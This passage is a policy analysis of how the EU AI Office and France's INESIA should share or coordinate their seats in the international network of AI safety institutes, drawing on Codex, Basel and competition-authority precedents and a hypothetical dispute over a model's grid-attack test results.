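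The Europeans could adopt these rules for the Network, but they would also need to let the other governments see a draft early enough to comment before publication. A Codex draft still has to go through formal meetings, where absent governments can object, whereas the Network can publish its advice as soon as the members agree.

#### Bank supervision

The Basel Committee sets global standards for supervising banks. Its *Organisation and governance* lists 45 members. Two are the European Central Bank and its supervisory arm, and 11 are national authorities from eight EU member states. The other 19 member states have no seat of their own.

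Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, each member sends one representative, and decisions have no legal force. The charter does not require the European members to agree on a position before a meeting, so they formally have separate seats, though they may well coordinate.

France can draw some support from this example, in which giving supervisory tasks to an EU institution did not end national participation abroad. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) gave the ECB important tasks, such as authorising banks and checking that they hold enough capital. More than a decade later, French and German supervisors still sit beside the ECB in Basel, and an official of the French supervisor co-chairs one of the committee's four main groups. The regulation also lets the ECB make arrangements with foreign supervisors and international organisations "without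 prejudice to the respective competences of the Member States", as quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 8 International relations* (2013).

But the national authorities on the Basel Committee still supervise banks. The Council left them tasks including consumer protection, the fight against money laundering and day-to-day checks. The committee's members are central banks and organisations with direct supervisory authority, so a body like INESIA would not qualify. Members also commit to applying the committee's standards at home, which France could not do for rules that only the Commission enforces.

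#### Competition authorities

The International Competition Network (ICN) resembles the AI evaluators' Network most closely in form. It is informal and voluntary, and its guidance is not binding. The ICN's *Operational Framework* (2025) admits national and multinational agencies with equal status. The Commission's competition department takes part, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reports in *DG Competition joins the ICN Framework for Competition Agency Procedures*. Italy's competition authority leads the secretariat, according to the ICN's *Statement of achievements* (2025). A member state can therefore play a central role in a network to which the Commission also belongs.

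Its working groups try to reach consensus. If they fail, they describe the different views in the published text where appropriate, and the text does not necessarily reflect any single member's opinion. This rule is useful for scientists, who may agree on a measurement but disagree about what it means.

National competition authorities in the EU can join their international network because they enforce competition law, applying the Union's rules alongside the Commission. No national body may enforce Chapter V of the AI Act, so France's claim to a seat among AI evaluators has to rest on what INESIA can contribute to testing. That is a sensible criterion for a scientific network, but it is not the one used in Basel or among competition authorities.

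### Coordination under the AI Act

The member states can already discuss the Network in the AI Board. Article 66 of the AI Act allows the Board to advise the Commission on international AI matters and to contribute to cooperation with authorities outside the EU and with international organisations. The Commission also asked the AI Office, in the January 2024 decision that created it, to contribute to a coherent Union approach to international AI initiatives, in cooperation with the member states.

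These provisions are much looser than the Codex arrangement. They set no deadline for circulating a draft and do not specify who decides if the Commission and a government disagree. The Board's advice does not bind the Commission, and Article 66 does not oblige France to show INESIA's proposals to the Board before taking them to the Network.

It is unclear whether INESIA and the AI Office agree on positions before meetings. UK AISI does not mention a joint European position in its account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. But a British institute might not know about preparations in Brussels, and a common text would not show whether two members had agreed on it before the meeting or during it.

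France and Germany may begin to act together within the wider European group. In July 2026 the two governments announced joint projects to advance a "shared voice in the global AI market", according to the summary of their statement in MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). They meant the partnership to complement EU frameworks. But if Germany joined the Network and the French and German institutes prepared proposals together, the other 25 EU governments might have less influence than they do now, unless Paris and Berlin also consulted them.

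### Proposals for changing the membership

In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed a tiered membership in which only core members, those with an institute, would vote. Associate members, whose efforts are at an early stage, would get selected resources and join working groups. Today France would probably qualify as a core member and Germany might, while most other member states would at best be associates. The Union itself does not fit any tier well.

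Codex offers a way to include the Union, but its voting rule would work oddly in the Network. Under that rule, the Union may cast only the votes of member states that belong to the body and are present. France is the only member state in the Network, so the Union would have one vote, and France could not vote whenever the Union did. The other 26 countries would add no votes. If the Network ever introduced voting, it would be simpler to give the Union one vote as a member and decide separately whether France and Germany should have their own.

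*Safer together*, a 2024 article based on research by the think tank The Future Society, presents the EU's membership as a model for institutes shared by a whole region. That model favours a strong common seat but does not require France to give up its own. The article also discusses a secretariat that rotates among members, as the G7's presidency does. If both the EU and France took part, Europe would get two turns, so the other members would have reason to ask whether the EU and France should share one.

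In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations questioned whether the AI Office was the right body to do a safety institute's work. It suggested that the Office might focus on regulation and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution, possibly a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. Such an institution could take over the EU's seat, or at least do the testing that supports the EU's participation. The evaluation capacity that the Commission plans for 2027 might grow into a similar body, but the Commission has not proposed giving it a seat.

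### Arguments for and against a separate French seat

Separate seats are least fair to countries without an institute. France can propose a test method directly, while Poland has to persuade the AI Office to propose it. France could reply that any member state may build an institute and ask to join, but this would be expensive for a small country, and 27 national institutes would waste scarce specialists. A single seat would remove France's advantage. Coordination would reduce it by letting Poland comment on French drafts, while keeping French testers in the Network.

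The AI Office also has the better claim to speak for the whole Union, since it represents member states that have no seat of their own. That claim is weaker if their governments do not know what it says on their behalf. A single seat would not fix this by itself, because the AI Office could still consult the member states as little as before.

The expertise argument for France has weakened as the AI Office has grown. The Centre for Future Generations found in 2024 that more than 100 days after the Office launched, it still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit. The Office has since staffed that unit and run its own tests in the Network.

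A second European evaluator is useful even when the first is competent. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sorted the possible joint work of the AI Office and the UK institute into four levels: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. They proposed that the two interpret some of the same results separately when the methods are uncertain, because comparing the interpretations could reveal something about the methods. The same reasoning applies to the AI Office and INESIA. Supporters of a single seat could answer that French testers might join the EU's delegation instead, but the testers would then presumably need the AI Office's agreement before contradicting it in a meeting.

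The need to share classified knowledge supports France's direct contacts with trusted partners much more than its seat in the Network. Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for evaluating national security risks may be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. A French security official, for example, may be able to discuss a cyberattack with a British colleague in more detail than a Commission employee could. But the Network's ten members have very different intelligence ties, so they are unlikely to exchange such details at a full meeting.

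Europe has two of the ten seats, but members do not vote, so they gain influence mainly by doing useful work. France supplied test material and the AI Office ran cybersecurity tests, which together gave Europe a larger part in the joint exercises than either could have had alone. Separate seats can reduce Europe's influence, however, if France and the AI Office contradict each other on policy, which is where coordination is most valuable.

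Partners outside Europe may find the arrangement confusing. NIST describes the Network as government bodies "from ten countries" and then lists both the European Union and France. This does no harm in a report on test settings, but when members discuss which models are dangerous, they need to know whether they are hearing a French scientist, the EU's regulator or an agreed European view. The Network could borrow the Codex rule that lets any member ask, or the EU and France could say which it is at the start.

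Adan and colleagues expect developers to prefer separate agreements with individual institutes over sharing sensitive information with the whole Network, partly because the AI Office can enforce the law and most other members cannot. France's seat doesn't remove this concern, since the AI Office hears what developers tell a full meeting whether or not INESIA is there. A developer that wants to talk to a European evaluator without the regulator present would have to approach INESIA outside the Network.

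### A disagreement over a dangerous capability

Suppose that in 2027 the Network tests a model that anyone can download. The model attempts 60 simulated attacks on the software that controls a power grid and completes 18 of them, or 30%. Six of those 18 cut off the electricity.

INESIA and the AI Office both accept the score, but only INESIA concludes that the model has a dangerous capability. The AI Office disagrees because the instructions for those six tasks named the program with the security flaw, and a real attacker would have to find that program. Such disagreements are to be expected, since the European Commission has noted that small changes in an evaluation's design can significantly affect its results.

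The dispute concerns the members because, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, their founding aims include shared approaches to interpreting test results.

#### With one seat

The AI Office tells the other members that the test does not show a dangerous capability. France's INESIA may have argued against this in Brussels, and the AI Office may choose to mention INESIA's doubts, but no existing rule requires it to. The Network might then move on without hearing the best argument for concern.

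A single seat would hide the disagreement only if France also kept quiet outside the Network. France could still publish INESIA's analysis or send it to the UK institute. The other members would then learn of the disagreement later, without both sides present to answer questions.

#### With separate seats

INESIA and the AI Office each present their conclusions. Testers from Japan or Britain can examine the logs, ask about the hint in the instructions and suggest another run. If INESIA and the AI Office still disagree, the Network can publish both views, as the competition authorities do.

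The AI Office would have to make clear that it was commenting on one test and not on whether the provider obeyed the law, because the developer might quote its opinion as proof that the European regulator had cleared the model. French officials would need to make equally clear that INESIA's conclusion was not the EU's. Most of the other 26 governments might first hear about the dispute when the Network published its report.

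#### With coordinated seats

A week before the meeting, INESIA sends its analysis to the AI Office and the other governments. The two teams find that they disagree only about the hint, so they repeat the six tasks without naming the faulty program. The AI Office will probably change its mind if the model still completes five of them, and INESIA probably will if it completes none.

If the model completes two, the teams may now agree about what it can do and still disagree about whether that is too dangerous. Adan and colleagues would leave decisions about how much risk is acceptable outside the Network, because evidence alone cannot settle them. The Europeans could present the new measurement together and explain their different conclusions separately. They could leave the decision about the model to the Commission and decisions about protecting the grid to national governments.

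Full Codex rules would work badly here because they would send the unresolved disagreement to the ambassadors, who could decide by majority what Europe should say but not whether the test was fair. The rules should therefore require consultation without requiring agreement.

Consultation also takes time, and INESIA might obtain its result only two days before the meeting. In Codex, when a new proposal comes up during a discussion, the Commission and member states may give an initial response without formally committing themselves, and then coordinate on the spot. INESIA could likewise present its result as a provisional French finding and tell the AI Office the same day.
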